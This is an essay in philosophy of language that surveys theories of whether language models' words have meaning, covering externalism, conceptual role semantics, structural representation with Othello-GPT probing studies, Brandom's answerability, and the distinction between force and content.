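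Intentions might still be needed when several people share a name, as the philosopher Aristotle and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis do. If a model writes that Aristotle taught Alexander the Great, the rest of the sentence makes clear which man is meant. But the chain of uses doesn't explain how the model produces text that fits one man and not the other. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, raises this problem for externalism and argues that the relations between words that the network has learned explain how it does this. These relations let it treat Paris in France differently from Paris in Texas.

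### Producers and consumers of a name

Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if it has no mental states with content. To decide whether its sentences mean anything, we should use a theory of language instead of the usual theories of how thoughts get their content. A base model may well fail a test based on those usual theories, because it has learned only to predict words. An English speaker doesn't have to give "bridge" a meaning, because the word had one before she was born. Grindrod thinks a model can rely on the existing language in the same way, even if people's intentions first gave that language its meaning.

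Grindrod then applies two theories, beginning with Evans's later account of names. Each name has a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with its bearer. A village doctor called Mary Okafor, for example, has neighbours who recognise her in the street and can add to what people know about her, such as that she has moved house. Evans calls them *producers* of the practice. A reader abroad who sees her name in a newspaper is a *consumer*. He relies on what the producers have passed on, but he can still use the name to talk about her. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

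Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They can give, rephrase and expand on information about a name's bearer. Some studies have tested whether models trained only to predict text can tell what kind of thing a name stands for, with promising early results. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, a model would have to identify Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation.

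Evans held that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which bearer of a shared name she is talking about. Grindrod drops this condition, but a consumer must still have stored the information that belongs to the practice, and Grindrod accepts that this too is a condition on the user's mind. This makes Evans's account an awkward choice for showing that the outputs would be meaningful even if nothing inside the model had content. If a network has stored the information that Aristotle taught Alexander, some state of the network seems to be about Aristotle. To deny this, Grindrod would have to say that the network encodes the fact without representing it.

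### Words as things that people copy

The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. It holds that words, like beavers' splashes, have functions that come from their history. People keep saying "The bridge is closed" because hearers usually learn something useful from it. If nearly all such reports were false, hearers would stop believing them, and speakers would have little reason to make them. Millikan calls this kind of effect a *stabilising function*, because it keeps speakers and hearers using the words in the same way. A sentence that states something has the function of giving hearers a true belief, and it keeps that function even if nobody hears it or the speaker is lying.

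Grindrod concludes that a model's sentence is meaningful if it belongs to this history of copying. To belong, the stabilising function must be part of the reason the words appeared on this occasion. Having the right shape isn't enough, since the ant's track has that too. A model learned when to produce "The bridge is closed" from many texts in which people used such words to tell each other things, so Grindrod thinks the function helps explain its output. By contrast, a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before it probably can't capture why people use the words when they do.

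This explanation is rather indirect, as Grindrod admits. It also makes it harder to exclude the parrot that repeats a sentence from the radio. The newsreader said the sentence because it was useful to listeners, and the parrot says it because the newsreader did, so the sentence's function is part of the reason the parrot says it too. The best reply is that the parrot will say it at any time, whereas the model tends to produce a sentence in the sort of text where people would have a use for it. If so, the model's output needs to depend on how people use the words, but the model doesn't have to want to tell anyone anything.

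### Adapting externalism to machines

Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers developed externalism with humans in mind and need to adapt it before applying it to AI. They imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, but it doesn't help.

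Cappelen and Dever think she is looking at the wrong thing. Examining a banknote's threads wouldn't reveal why it is valuable. Similarly, Lucie's score is about credit because of SmartCredit's connection with people and their practices. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those human assessors had given. If they had trained the same network on different judgements, it might have predicted people's favourite films instead.

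Existing theories are hard to apply to machines because they refer to things that machines may not have, such as the intentions in Kripke's theory or a history of natural selection. Cappelen and Dever propose to remove the features of these theories that only reflect how humans happen to communicate, while keeping enough detail for the theories to be informative. To decide what to keep, they adapt Timothy Williamson's principle that we should interpret people in the way that gives them the most knowledge. They would instead interpret an AI system in the way that gives us the most knowledge, because we attribute content to its outputs to learn from them.

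This principle works well for Lucie's score, since the bank can learn something by reading it as a credit assessment and nothing by reading it as her shoe size. But Lederman and Mahowald have a good counterexample. Suppose a species of frog evolves to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak happens to sound like "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather by taking the croak as the English word, but it isn't that word, because the frogs didn't get it from English speakers. So what readers can learn from an output doesn't seem to be enough to give it a meaning in their language. It must also have come from that language in the right way.

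### Libraries and new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, as technologies for passing on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view *bibliotechnism*, and add the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If bibliotechnism is correct, a model's words can have only *derivative* meaning, like the words on a photocopy, which mean something because an author's words did.

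Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original sentence to copy. Lederman and Mahowald begin their answer with a program that picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word is a copy of a meaningful one, but the program could produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" only by chance. They judge that such a sentence has no meaning as a whole, because nothing about the originals explains why these words came together.

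Next they consider a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it before. The program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence, and that structure combines the words into a claim.

Lederman and Mahowald think a language model, though it doesn't work from a single original, preserves a more general property they call intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So both the words and their intelligibility come from human writing. This is a plausible account of the base model's flood bulletin, and it also explains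 how the bulletin can be false, since a sentence can be intelligible without being true.

### Names that a model introduces

New names are harder to explain on this view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. But as far as anyone knows, nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the model had no earlier use of the name to inherit.

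The problem is more serious if the thing named is also new. Suppose a user asks a model to draw a house out of keyboard characters and name its windows. The model draws the house and writes, "The left window is Vosk and the right window is Tirrel. Vosk is larger than Tirrel." The last sentence seems to be true or false of the drawing, yet nobody could have named these windows earlier, because they didn't exist.

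Lederman and Mahowald look for people whose intentions might have given such names their reference:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** They may have steered it towards meaningful text, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures in general. But another team might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the same text then meant nothing.
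- **The user.** She may intend "Vosk" to stand for whatever the model names. But a random process could have produced the same prompt, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option for bibliotechnists, but a theory based on readers has to avoid giving meaning to the frogs' croaks.

They suggest that we could instead accept that models have intentions. They appeal to *interpretationism*, a view close to Dennett's, on which a system has whatever beliefs, desires and intentions explain its behaviour well. For example, if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict much of what it will write about Lu by supposing that it believes this. We could not in practice calculate the same predictions from its weights. If a model can also have intentions, it can introduce a name as a person does, by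 intending to use that name for something.

The drawing doesn't require this solution. Kripke allowed that people can introduce a name with a description, as when someone decides to call the first buyer of a book "Alfred". The words "the left window" inherit their meaning, and English speakers use sentences like "The left window is Vosk" to introduce names. If a new sentence can be meaningful without an intention, as Lederman and Mahowald argue, it seems this one could connect "Vosk" with the window. They could reply that on the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention even when the speaker uses a description, but they have already accepted that a model's other sentences don't need one.

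Marion Starlight is different because the description is less precise. Much of it also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was executed on the same day. If the model intended to write about Robespierre, the name would refer to him, but the fact that attributing beliefs to the model is often useful doesn't show that it had this intention. We would need evidence about this particular case, which we could get by running the model many times from the end of its description and asking who Marion Starlight was. If it always answered "Robespierre", that would be some evidence that it had been writing about him. If it sometimes answered "Saint-Just", the better explanation would be that it had never settled on either.

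Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a different response, that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but its new names don't refer. This would be implausible for Vosk. It would be less implausible for Marion Starlight, because the rest of the text could still be meaningful if the name didn't pick out one man.

### Whether the meaning belongs to the system

If a model's words get their meaning from other people's use of them, that meaning might belong only to those people. We can test this with Putnam's planets. Imagine that writers on Earth and Twin Earth have produced exactly the same texts, none of which mention chemistry, and that developers on each planet train a model on them in the same way. The two models will be identical. But if their words inherit their reference, "water" refers to H₂O when the Earth model writes it and to XYZ when the Twin Earth model does, and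 this difference comes from outside the models.

But the same is true of human speakers. Two people who knew no chemistry could be alike in every relevant way, and on Putnam's view their words would still refer to different liquids. Tom also depends entirely on other people to refer to Aristotle. If a meaning is a speaker's own only when something inside him fixes it, then Tom's question about Aristotle isn't his own, and neither is most of what anyone says about the distant past.

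A better reason to treat models differently is that they depend on people for *all* their words. Tom has never met Aristotle, but he has met cats and can tell people things about them that nobody has written down. A model trained only on text is not a producer in Evans's sense. It could become one if developers connected it to a camera and it learned to recognise particular things and report what happened to them. Its reports would then add to what people know about those things, as the neighbours' reports add to what people know about Dr Okafor.

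Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of a model's words derivative if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. This is partly a matter of definition, because they stipulate that only agents produce words with any other kind of meaning. Grindrod argues that a model without such states can use words in the same sense as other consumers. The photocopier example supports Lederman and Mahowald's description, because a photocopier passes on meaning without using words. The example of Tom supports Grindrod's, because Tom uses the name even though he depends on others. Like Tom, a base model can put the name into new sentences that suit the context. But Tom wants to know the answer to his question, and nothing in the chain of uses shows that the model wants anything.

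Grindrod also imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language in which no expression stands for anything. The model would probably learn to continue texts in this language as fluently as other models continue English. On the externalist view, its sentences would still be about nothing, because they would have no earlier reference to inherit. English words refer to things because people introduced them for that purpose and found them useful enough to keep. A model may be able to inherit their meaning without having any purpose of its own, but only because people had purposes in using them.

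## The view that inner structure or a role in inference is enough

The model Grindrod imagines has learned a language in which no expression stands for anything, but it has learned how the expressions relate to one another. Some philosophers and psychologists think meaning comes from relations of this kind, so that what a state means depends on its place among the system's other states. If they are right, we can find out whether a model represents anything by looking inside it, without asking what it was made for or whether it wants anything.

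### Meaning as a role in thought

According to *conceptual role semantics*, a concept's meaning depends on how it connects with other concepts in someone's thinking. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this theory to language models. They first reject the assumption, which they find in Bender and Koller's octopus story, that words get their meaning from what they refer to. There are no aphid-sized accordions and there couldn't be a perpetual motion machine, but we understand both phrases.

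They think reference matters less than we expect, even for ordinary objects such as postage stamps. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. Nobody thinks of all these possibilities when learning the word. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered, so the concept depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

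On this view, a model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters to have them delivered has learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach a model such connections because people's concepts shaped the text, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have fully human concepts. The octopus, for example, lacks part of the concept of a coconut because it doesn't know what coconuts look like.

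Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can only tell what a system means by examining how its inner states are related, not from its training data, architecture or training objective. They think models probably also plan what they write to some extent, but their case for meaning doesn't depend on this.

One of Piantadosi and Hill's examples suggests a difficulty. The equation *f* = *m* · *a* connects force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. But swapping *m* and *a* leaves the equation the same, so it doesn't determine which letter stands for mass. We could add that acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, but then something must make "velocity" mean velocity. More connections will rule out more interpretations, but they only connect states with other states. Putnam's two planets raise the same problem, because people there can have the same thoughts about "water"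 while their words refer to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill allow contact with the world to be part of a concept's role where it matters. This seems sensible, but then inner relations alone don't determine what "water" is about.

Mistakes are also hard to explain. Suppose Omar thinks whales are fish. If what he means by "whale" depends on every inference he draws, then being a fish is part of what he means, and it's unclear how he could be wrong. To call him wrong, we need a standard other than his habits of thought. It could come from the world, if his thoughts are supposed to match the structure of things, or from other people, if they can hold him to the usual meaning of the word.

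### Maps inside a system

In theories of *structural representation*, the standard comes from the world. The distances between the dots on a map mirror the distances between towns, and inner states can represent things in a similar way, according to these theories. Suppose a relation *R* holds between some inner states, and a relation *S* between some things outside. A matching *f* of states to things preserves the structure if, for any states *a* and *b*, *R*(*a*, *b*) holds exactly when *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) does.

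The relation inside a system doesn't have to be of the same kind as the relation it mirrors. In a rat's brain, the cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, so the strength of the connection mirrors how close the places are, wherever the cells are. Some models of route planning suggest that the brain can run this network while the rat stays still, and so find the shortest way to food.

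In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Williams asks whether such structures could give content about the world to a model that has only received text. He reports several studies that found structures of the right sort. One, from 2021, compared a model's inner states for words like "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" with a standard three-dimensional chart of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar states, though the match was modest. Another, by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, found that activity along certain directions inside a model followed the order in which events happened, with similar results for the locations of places.

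Williams doesn't think these findings are enough to show that the models represent colours or places, because matching structures are very easy to find.

### Three towns and three inner states

Suppose that Ashby, Burley and Cobham lie in that order along a straight road, and each is ten kilometres from the next. A system has three inner states, X, Y and Z. It can switch easily between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not between X and Z. There are six ways to match the states to the towns:

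| X | Y | Z | Pairs of states matched to neighbouring towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Burley | Cobham | X–Y and Y–Z |
| Cobham | Burley | Ashby | X–Y and Y–Z |
| Burley | Ashby | Cobham | X–Y and X–Z |
| Burley | Cobham | Ashby | X–Y and X–Z |
| Ashby | Cobham | Burley | X–Z and Y–Z |
| Cobham | Ashby | Burley | X–Z and Y–Z |

In the first two matchings, the system can switch easily between two states exactly when the towns matched to them are neighbours. Both preserve the structure equally well, so it doesn't settle whether X stands for Ashby or Cobham. More detail could settle this. If Cobham were twice as far from Burley as Ashby is, and switching between Y and Z took twice as long as switching between X and Y, only the first matching would fit. But the states would also fit three towns in another country with the same spacing, or three sisters with the same gaps between their ages.

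In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem while discussing Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. In mathematics, a relation can be any set of pairs, whether or not the pairs have anything else in common. So X–Y and X–Z also make up a relation, and the third and fourth matchings preserve it. The last two preserve the relation made up of X–Z and Y–Z. If every relation counts, all six matchings preserve the structure of the towns, and saying that the states share this structure means only that there are three states and three towns.

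The usual reply is that a structure represents something only if the system *exploits* it. Williams, who draws on Shea's work, divides this into two questions. The first is whether the relation between the states affects what the system does. The neurons in someone's brain might differ slightly in colour in a way that happens to mirror something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. In the example with the towns, ease of switching affects how the system behaves, but the other two relations do not. This leaves the first two matchings.

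The second question is whether the system succeeds because its structure matches these particular things. The distances between states in a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. If our system uses its states to plan journeys, and the journeys go well because X goes with Ashby and Z with Cobham, then only that matching explains its success. This also rules out the sisters, because their ages have nothing to do with the journeys.

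### The board inside Othello-GPT

Some of the clearest evidence that a model can be sensitive to its inner structure comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games, each recorded as a list of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The researchers did not give it the rules or the layout of the board.

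After training, only 0.01% of the moves the model rated most likely were illegal, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it wasn't just repeating memorized games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the model again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts the board from the model's inner activity. At one layer, the probe was wrong about a square's contents 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for an untrained model. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. But Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, explain that Nanda and colleagues later got the error rate below 10% with a simple probe that predicted whether a disc belonged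 to the player whose turn it was, instead of whether it was black or white.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the encoded board:

1. They gave the model part of a game and chose one square.
2. They adjusted the model's inner activity until the probe read that square differently, for example as black instead of white. They repeated this in later layers, which could otherwise have restored the old board.
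3. They let the model finish its calculation, and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

In 1,000 positions from legal play, the altered model wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves. The model's original predictions, checked against the altered board, had an average of 2.68 such errors. In 1,000 other positions, which no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model therefore uses the information it contains about the board to work out which moves are legal.

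This is strong evidence for a causal role, but it doesn't settle what the states are about. They fit a wooden board with discs and a grid of lamps equally well, provided the lamps follow the same rules. Othello is also an unusually convenient case because the list of moves determines the board position, whereas a sentence about a bridge doesn't determine whether the bridge is closed.

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that their inner states were very similar. An algorithm could line up the states of different models without being told which ones went together, with a reported accuracy of up to 99%. They see this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn from form alone. The result makes it less likely that the representation of the board was an accident of one network or one probe. But matching one model with another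 doesn't solve Newman's problem, because the structure the models share may fit many different things.

### Cities or sentences about cities

People often mention nearby cities together, so patterns in ordinary text partly mirror geography. A model trained on that text might have an inner "map" that fits the world only because it fits those patterns. Its states would then represent facts about words, and their match with real cities would be a side effect.

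Williams describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes close to testing this. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activity of two language models when an input named a city. When they pushed this activity away from the correct coordinates, the models got worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. So the models seem to use something that corresponds to location, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a structure based on word patterns.

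Williams proposes a way to make this comparison. Patterns in text can differ from the facts about capitals, since texts may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's states to fit the actual capitals more closely, then separately adjust them to fit common word pairings. If the first adjustment helped the model more, this would be evidence that the model exploits a structure in the world.

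We can use Williams's test to determine what a structure represents only if we know what the system is supposed to do, because that determines what counts as helping. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams looks to the model's training to decide which task it has.

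### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three senses in which scientists talk about representation. In the weakest sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about. In a stronger sense, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a form that the system could use. In the strongest sense, the system must actually use the information. For example, the signals that leave the eye carry information about which objects are in view, but the brain must process them further before it can easily use it.

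Recent experiments show that inner structure and a role in inference can occur separately in language models. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) took words that are unrelated in ordinary English and placed them at random on a grid. They then gave models a long list of these words, made by moving at random between neighboring squares. As the list grew, the models' inner states for the words came to mirror the grid.

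Lepori and colleagues then tested whether four openly available models could use the grid. They gave each model examples of a rule, such as going from a word to the one two squares below it, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the 4-by-4 grid, the models got only about 40% right, and they did worse on most other versions. Some scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid when the prompt stated each word's position, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. In another test, the models could reliably continue the list of words if it was part of their own response, but struggled if it was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards. Their inner states mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call a state *inert* if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it for the task.

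Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that a model can start to use such a structure if its prompt includes worked examples. Each example used a different arrangement of words and showed the correct answer. Probes could read the grid equally well with or without the examples, but the models answered more accurately with them. They then erased the part of the inner activity that encoded the grid, and compared this with erasing an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the grid did more harm than erasing the unrelated part, and this difference was larger when the examples were present, which suggests that the model was relying on the grid more.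 They describe this use as partial, and note that the examples also helped in other ways, such as letting the model rule out some answers.

So a successful probe doesn't show that a state represents something *for the model*. A botanist can read wet and dry years from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use them as a record. The experiments also make it hard to say in general whether a model has a representation of the grid, since it can use a structure for one task and fail to use it for another.

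### Whether "exploits" brings purpose back

Being affected by a structure requires no purpose, but it is not enough for exploiting that structure. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto can soak up spilled milk. The map then affects what happens, but nobody is using the information in it.

Yetman asks for more than this. He thinks a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind this behaviour. Shea's theory also requires robust behaviour, but Yetman thinks it wrongly ties representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map of Toronto.

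The example is convincing for paper maps, but this may be because people made the map to show Toronto. Inner states don't have makers who intend them to stand for anything. Suppose that whenever our system is in state X, it travels to Cobham. X may misrepresent Ashby or correctly represent Cobham, and the system's behaviour is equally robust on both descriptions. We could ask which town X carries information about, but this raises the old problem that a correlation includes the cases we want to call mistakes. If learning kept X because it used to get the system to Ashby, we can say the system is now making a mistake.

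Baker and colleagues make a similar point about people who see faces in electric sockets. A brain area that responds to a socket as it does to a face misrepresents the socket only if we assume that the area has a function, such as helping someone recognise other people.

Structural theories therefore seem to need a purpose to explain error, but a function may be enough. When Li and colleagues change Othello-GPT's internal state for a disc from white to black, the model predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. It then seems to misrepresent the board. A function can explain this error if training kept such states because they helped the model predict legal moves when they matched the board. This explanation doesn't require the model to want anything. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) contrasts Othello-GPT's training with that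 of AlphaZero, which learned to win games. Othello-GPT learned only to predict legal moves, from games that nobody was trying to win.

### Brandom's parrot

The philosopher Robert Brandom instead takes the standard from other people. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a person who says the same words, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red. A person who calls a tomato red is committed to its being coloured and can't consistently add that it is green all over. If someone asks how she knows, she can say that she saw it in good light. The parrot doesn't treat its squawk as a reason for anything else and can't give a reason for it.

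Like Piantadosi and Hill, Brandom explains meaning by connections between claims, but he means connections that speakers *ought* to respect, whether or not they do. Members of a community keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. This explains Omar's mistake. By calling an animal a whale, he has committed himself to its being a mammal, even if he doesn't know it, because other speakers will hold him to that. His error doesn't depend on any function that evolution or learning gave his inner states.

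A language model trained only on text is almost the reverse of the parrot. It has never seen anything red, but it can produce many of the sentences that follow from "this is scarlet". A person born blind can also reason about red things and rely on others to say which things are red, so the model's lack of sight doesn't clearly prevent it from having the concept. But answering for a claim takes more than producing a sentence that would be a good reason for it. Suppose a model writes that a bridge is closed and cites a flood warning. The user replies that the warning is a year old. If the model agrees but goes on planning around the closed bridge, its agreement counts for little. To answer for the claim, the model would have to withdraw it, find a better reason for it, or at least stop relying on it.

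A system may need an aim of its own to be answerable for its claims. Criticism seems to have no force against something that doesn't care whether its claims are right, which fits Haugeland's idea that a speaker must have a stake in what it says. The clerk at the roads office is answerable for a mistake about the bridge even if she doesn't care about it, though perhaps only because she wants to keep her job. A rail company is also answerable for its timetable, but its staff have aims, and they are the ones who answer for it. If only the people who deploy a chatbot can answer for its claims, the claims may be theirs rather than the chatbot's.

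Brandom explains wanting by the commitments people undertake in reasoning. In his example, someone reasons, "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella." On his account, if she says that she wants to stay dry, she makes explicit that she endorses this kind of inference. Because he explains wanting this way, he can't also require that people have desires before they can undertake any commitments.

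We can also imagine a system that discusses only mathematics. It offers proofs, withdraws a theorem when someone finds a gap in the proof, and stops using that theorem in later proofs. It seems answerable for its claims, though it may want nothing outside the discussion. Someone could reply that it must at least be trying to get its proofs right. If a settled tendency to correct its claims in response to reasons counts as trying, then being answerable does give a system an aim of its own, though a minimal one. If trying requires more, such as caring about the result, the mathematical system suggests that a system can be answerable without trying.

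Brandom's condition applies to speakers. If a parrot squawks "That's red" at a lime, a visitor can still call that false without supposing that the parrot has anything to take back.

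## Whether a sentence keeps its content when it is used for nothing

A parrot's squawk can be false even though the parrot has claimed nothing, and people also produce sentences without claiming anything. A tour guide might mutter "Lisbon is north of Madrid" in her sleep. Lisbon is south of Madrid, so if her sentence keeps its usual content, it is false, even though she wasn't using it for anything.

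### Seven ways to produce a false sentence

The table compares seven ways the sentence "Lisbon is north of Madrid" could arise, from pure chance to an honest mistake. In the second column, "function" means the effect that keeps English speakers using such sentences, which is telling people where places are.

| How the sentence comes about | Function | Assigned purpose | Producer's own aim | Communicative intention |
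|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ant's track happens to spell it | None | None | None that the words serve | None |
| The guide mutters it in her sleep | Yes | None | Probably none | Probably none |
| A pupil recites it while thinking about lunch | Yes | The teacher wants him to practise | To get to the end | None |
| A grammar book gives it as an example | Yes | To illustrate a construction | The author wants to teach grammar | To show how the construction works |
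| An actor says it on stage | Yes | To serve the play | To perform well | Perhaps to get the audience to imagine it |
| A man at a party says it to sound well travelled, without caring whether it is true | Yes | None | To impress people | To get them to believe it |
| The guide misreads a map and tells a tourist | Yes | Her employer wants her to inform tourists | To help the tourist | To get the tourist to believe it |

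Only the ant's track lacks every kind of purpose. The guide's sleep talk is an imperfect example of aimless speech, because she may be dreaming that she is giving someone directions. The pupil is a clearer example. He wants to get to the end, but any other sentence would have served that aim just as well.

Whoever wrote the grammar book may have chosen the sentence carefully, but for aims that don't depend on where Lisbon is. A reader who complains that Lisbon is south of Madrid has missed the point of the example, but he has understood the sentence and is right that it is false. So a sentence can apparently misrepresent the world even if nobody is using it to describe the world.

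García-Carpintero would disagree about the pupil. In *Pretense, Cancellation, and the Act Theory of Propositions*, he holds that when someone makes the sounds of a sentence only to practise elocution, the sounds don't represent anything. This is plausible if it means that the pupil doesn't represent Lisbon as being anywhere. But the English sentence he recites, unlike a string of nonsense syllables, still has content about Lisbon, because a classmate who was listening could understand the claim and look it up.

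### What an "if" clause shows

Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, distinguished between grasping a thought, judging it true and expressing that judgement in an assertion. By a thought he meant the content of a sentence, not an event in somebody's mind. Philosophers now use the word *force* for what a speaker does with a content, such as asserting it or asking about it. On the usual view, "Lisbon is north of Madrid" and "Is Lisbon north of Madrid?" have the same content but different force.

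In 1965 Peter Geach gave an influential argument for separating the two. Suppose the guide misreads her map and reasons as follows:

1. If Lisbon is north of Madrid, it is north of Toledo.
2. Lisbon is north of Madrid.
3. So Lisbon is north of Toledo.

The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. The guide asserts that Lisbon is north of Madrid in the second step but not in the first, which someone with a better map could also accept. If asserting were part of what these words mean, their meaning would change between the two steps and the conclusion wouldn't follow, just as it wouldn't if "bank" meant the side of a river in one premise and a business in the other. Since the conclusion does follow, the words must have the same content whether or not she asserts them.

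Schmitz and Mras note in their *Introduction* to a volume on force and content that "or" and "not" support the same argument, but "and" doesn't, because someone who says "It rained and the streets got wet" has asserted both parts. Adding words can't supply the missing force either. Frege pointed out in 1892 that an actor who says on stage that a thought is true still hasn't asserted anything.

A speaker uses an "if" clause to work out what follows from what, so Geach's argument shows only that a sentence can have content without being asserted. But the argument also makes it hard to see how the content could come from any other aim the speaker has on that occasion. She can assert, suppose, deny or ask about the same content, so it doesn't seem to depend on which of these she does. It would be strange if the content disappeared when she did none of them.

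### Hanks on taking a stand

In *Varieties of cancellation*, the philosopher Peter Hanks argues that something can be true or false only if it takes a stand on how things are. People take a stand by judging and asserting. He concludes that the idea of content that is true or false but free of force is "incoherent".

He supports this with an old puzzle about what holds a content together. Lisbon, Madrid and the relation of being north of something make up a list, and a list isn't true or false. Hanks says that someone has to apply the relation to the two cities, an act he calls predicating, and that this act already commits the person to things being that way. A proposition, his word for a content, is a type of act that many people can perform. Stokke (2016), in *Propositional Content*, a review of Hanks's book of the same name, gives his notation for the proposition that Clinton is eloquent:

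⊢ ⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩

The sign ⊢ stands for predicating. A question mark replaces it when someone asks whether Clinton is eloquent, and an exclamation mark replaces it when someone orders her to be eloquent. Hanks also holds that a type of act exists even if nobody has ever performed it. He can therefore allow that the sentence in the grammar book has a content, even if nobody has ever believed or claimed that Lisbon is north of Madrid.

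The "if" clause is a harder case for Hanks. He accepts, in *On cancellation*, that people who assert an "either … or" sentence don't assert its parts, and the same goes for "if". He argues that they still predicate, but in a context that *cancels* the usual consequences. He compares this with American football, where tackling an opponent in the right part of the field scores points for a "safety", but the same tackle in a different context doesn't. The tackle is like predicating, and the score is like asserting.

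García-Carpintero objects that the comparison fails. The bare physical tackle corresponds to making the sounds of a sentence, and sounds alone have no content. Hanks needs an example of something that still has truth conditions after it has lost its force, and the tackle isn't one.

Many critics have also raised a dilemma. If cancelling removes the speaker's commitment, then by Hanks's own argument nothing is left to hold the content together. If the commitment stays, the guide's "if" clause commits her to a claim that she may think is false. Hanks replies that when an act is cancelled, the context adds something to it and takes nothing away. But Stokke asks why we shouldn't also say that ordinary assertion adds something, namely a context in which predicating counts as asserting. Predicating would then be neutral in itself, as Geach thought content was.

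Hanks uses the example of an actor to show that the two contexts differ. Even an actor who believes his lines can't assert them without stepping out of the play, so the theatre must override something already there. García-Carpintero answers with a passage from Karen Joy Fowler's novel *We Are All Completely Beside Ourselves* about two dolphins that activists released from the University of Hawaii in 1977. Readers could rightly complain if the release had never happened, so Fowler seems to be asserting it without leaving the fiction. A novelist has more freedom than an actor, but the example shows that fiction doesn't automatically prevent assertion.

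François Recanati has proposed that people *simulate* an assertion in such cases. Suppose Bert calls Alex an idiot and she replies, "I am an idiot. Very nice of you." She is echoing his assertion without making one of her own. García-Carpintero accepts this account of irony and of much fiction, but he sees no evidence that we simulate an assertion whenever we understand an "if" clause. There seems to be no evidence that someone reading a grammar book does so either.

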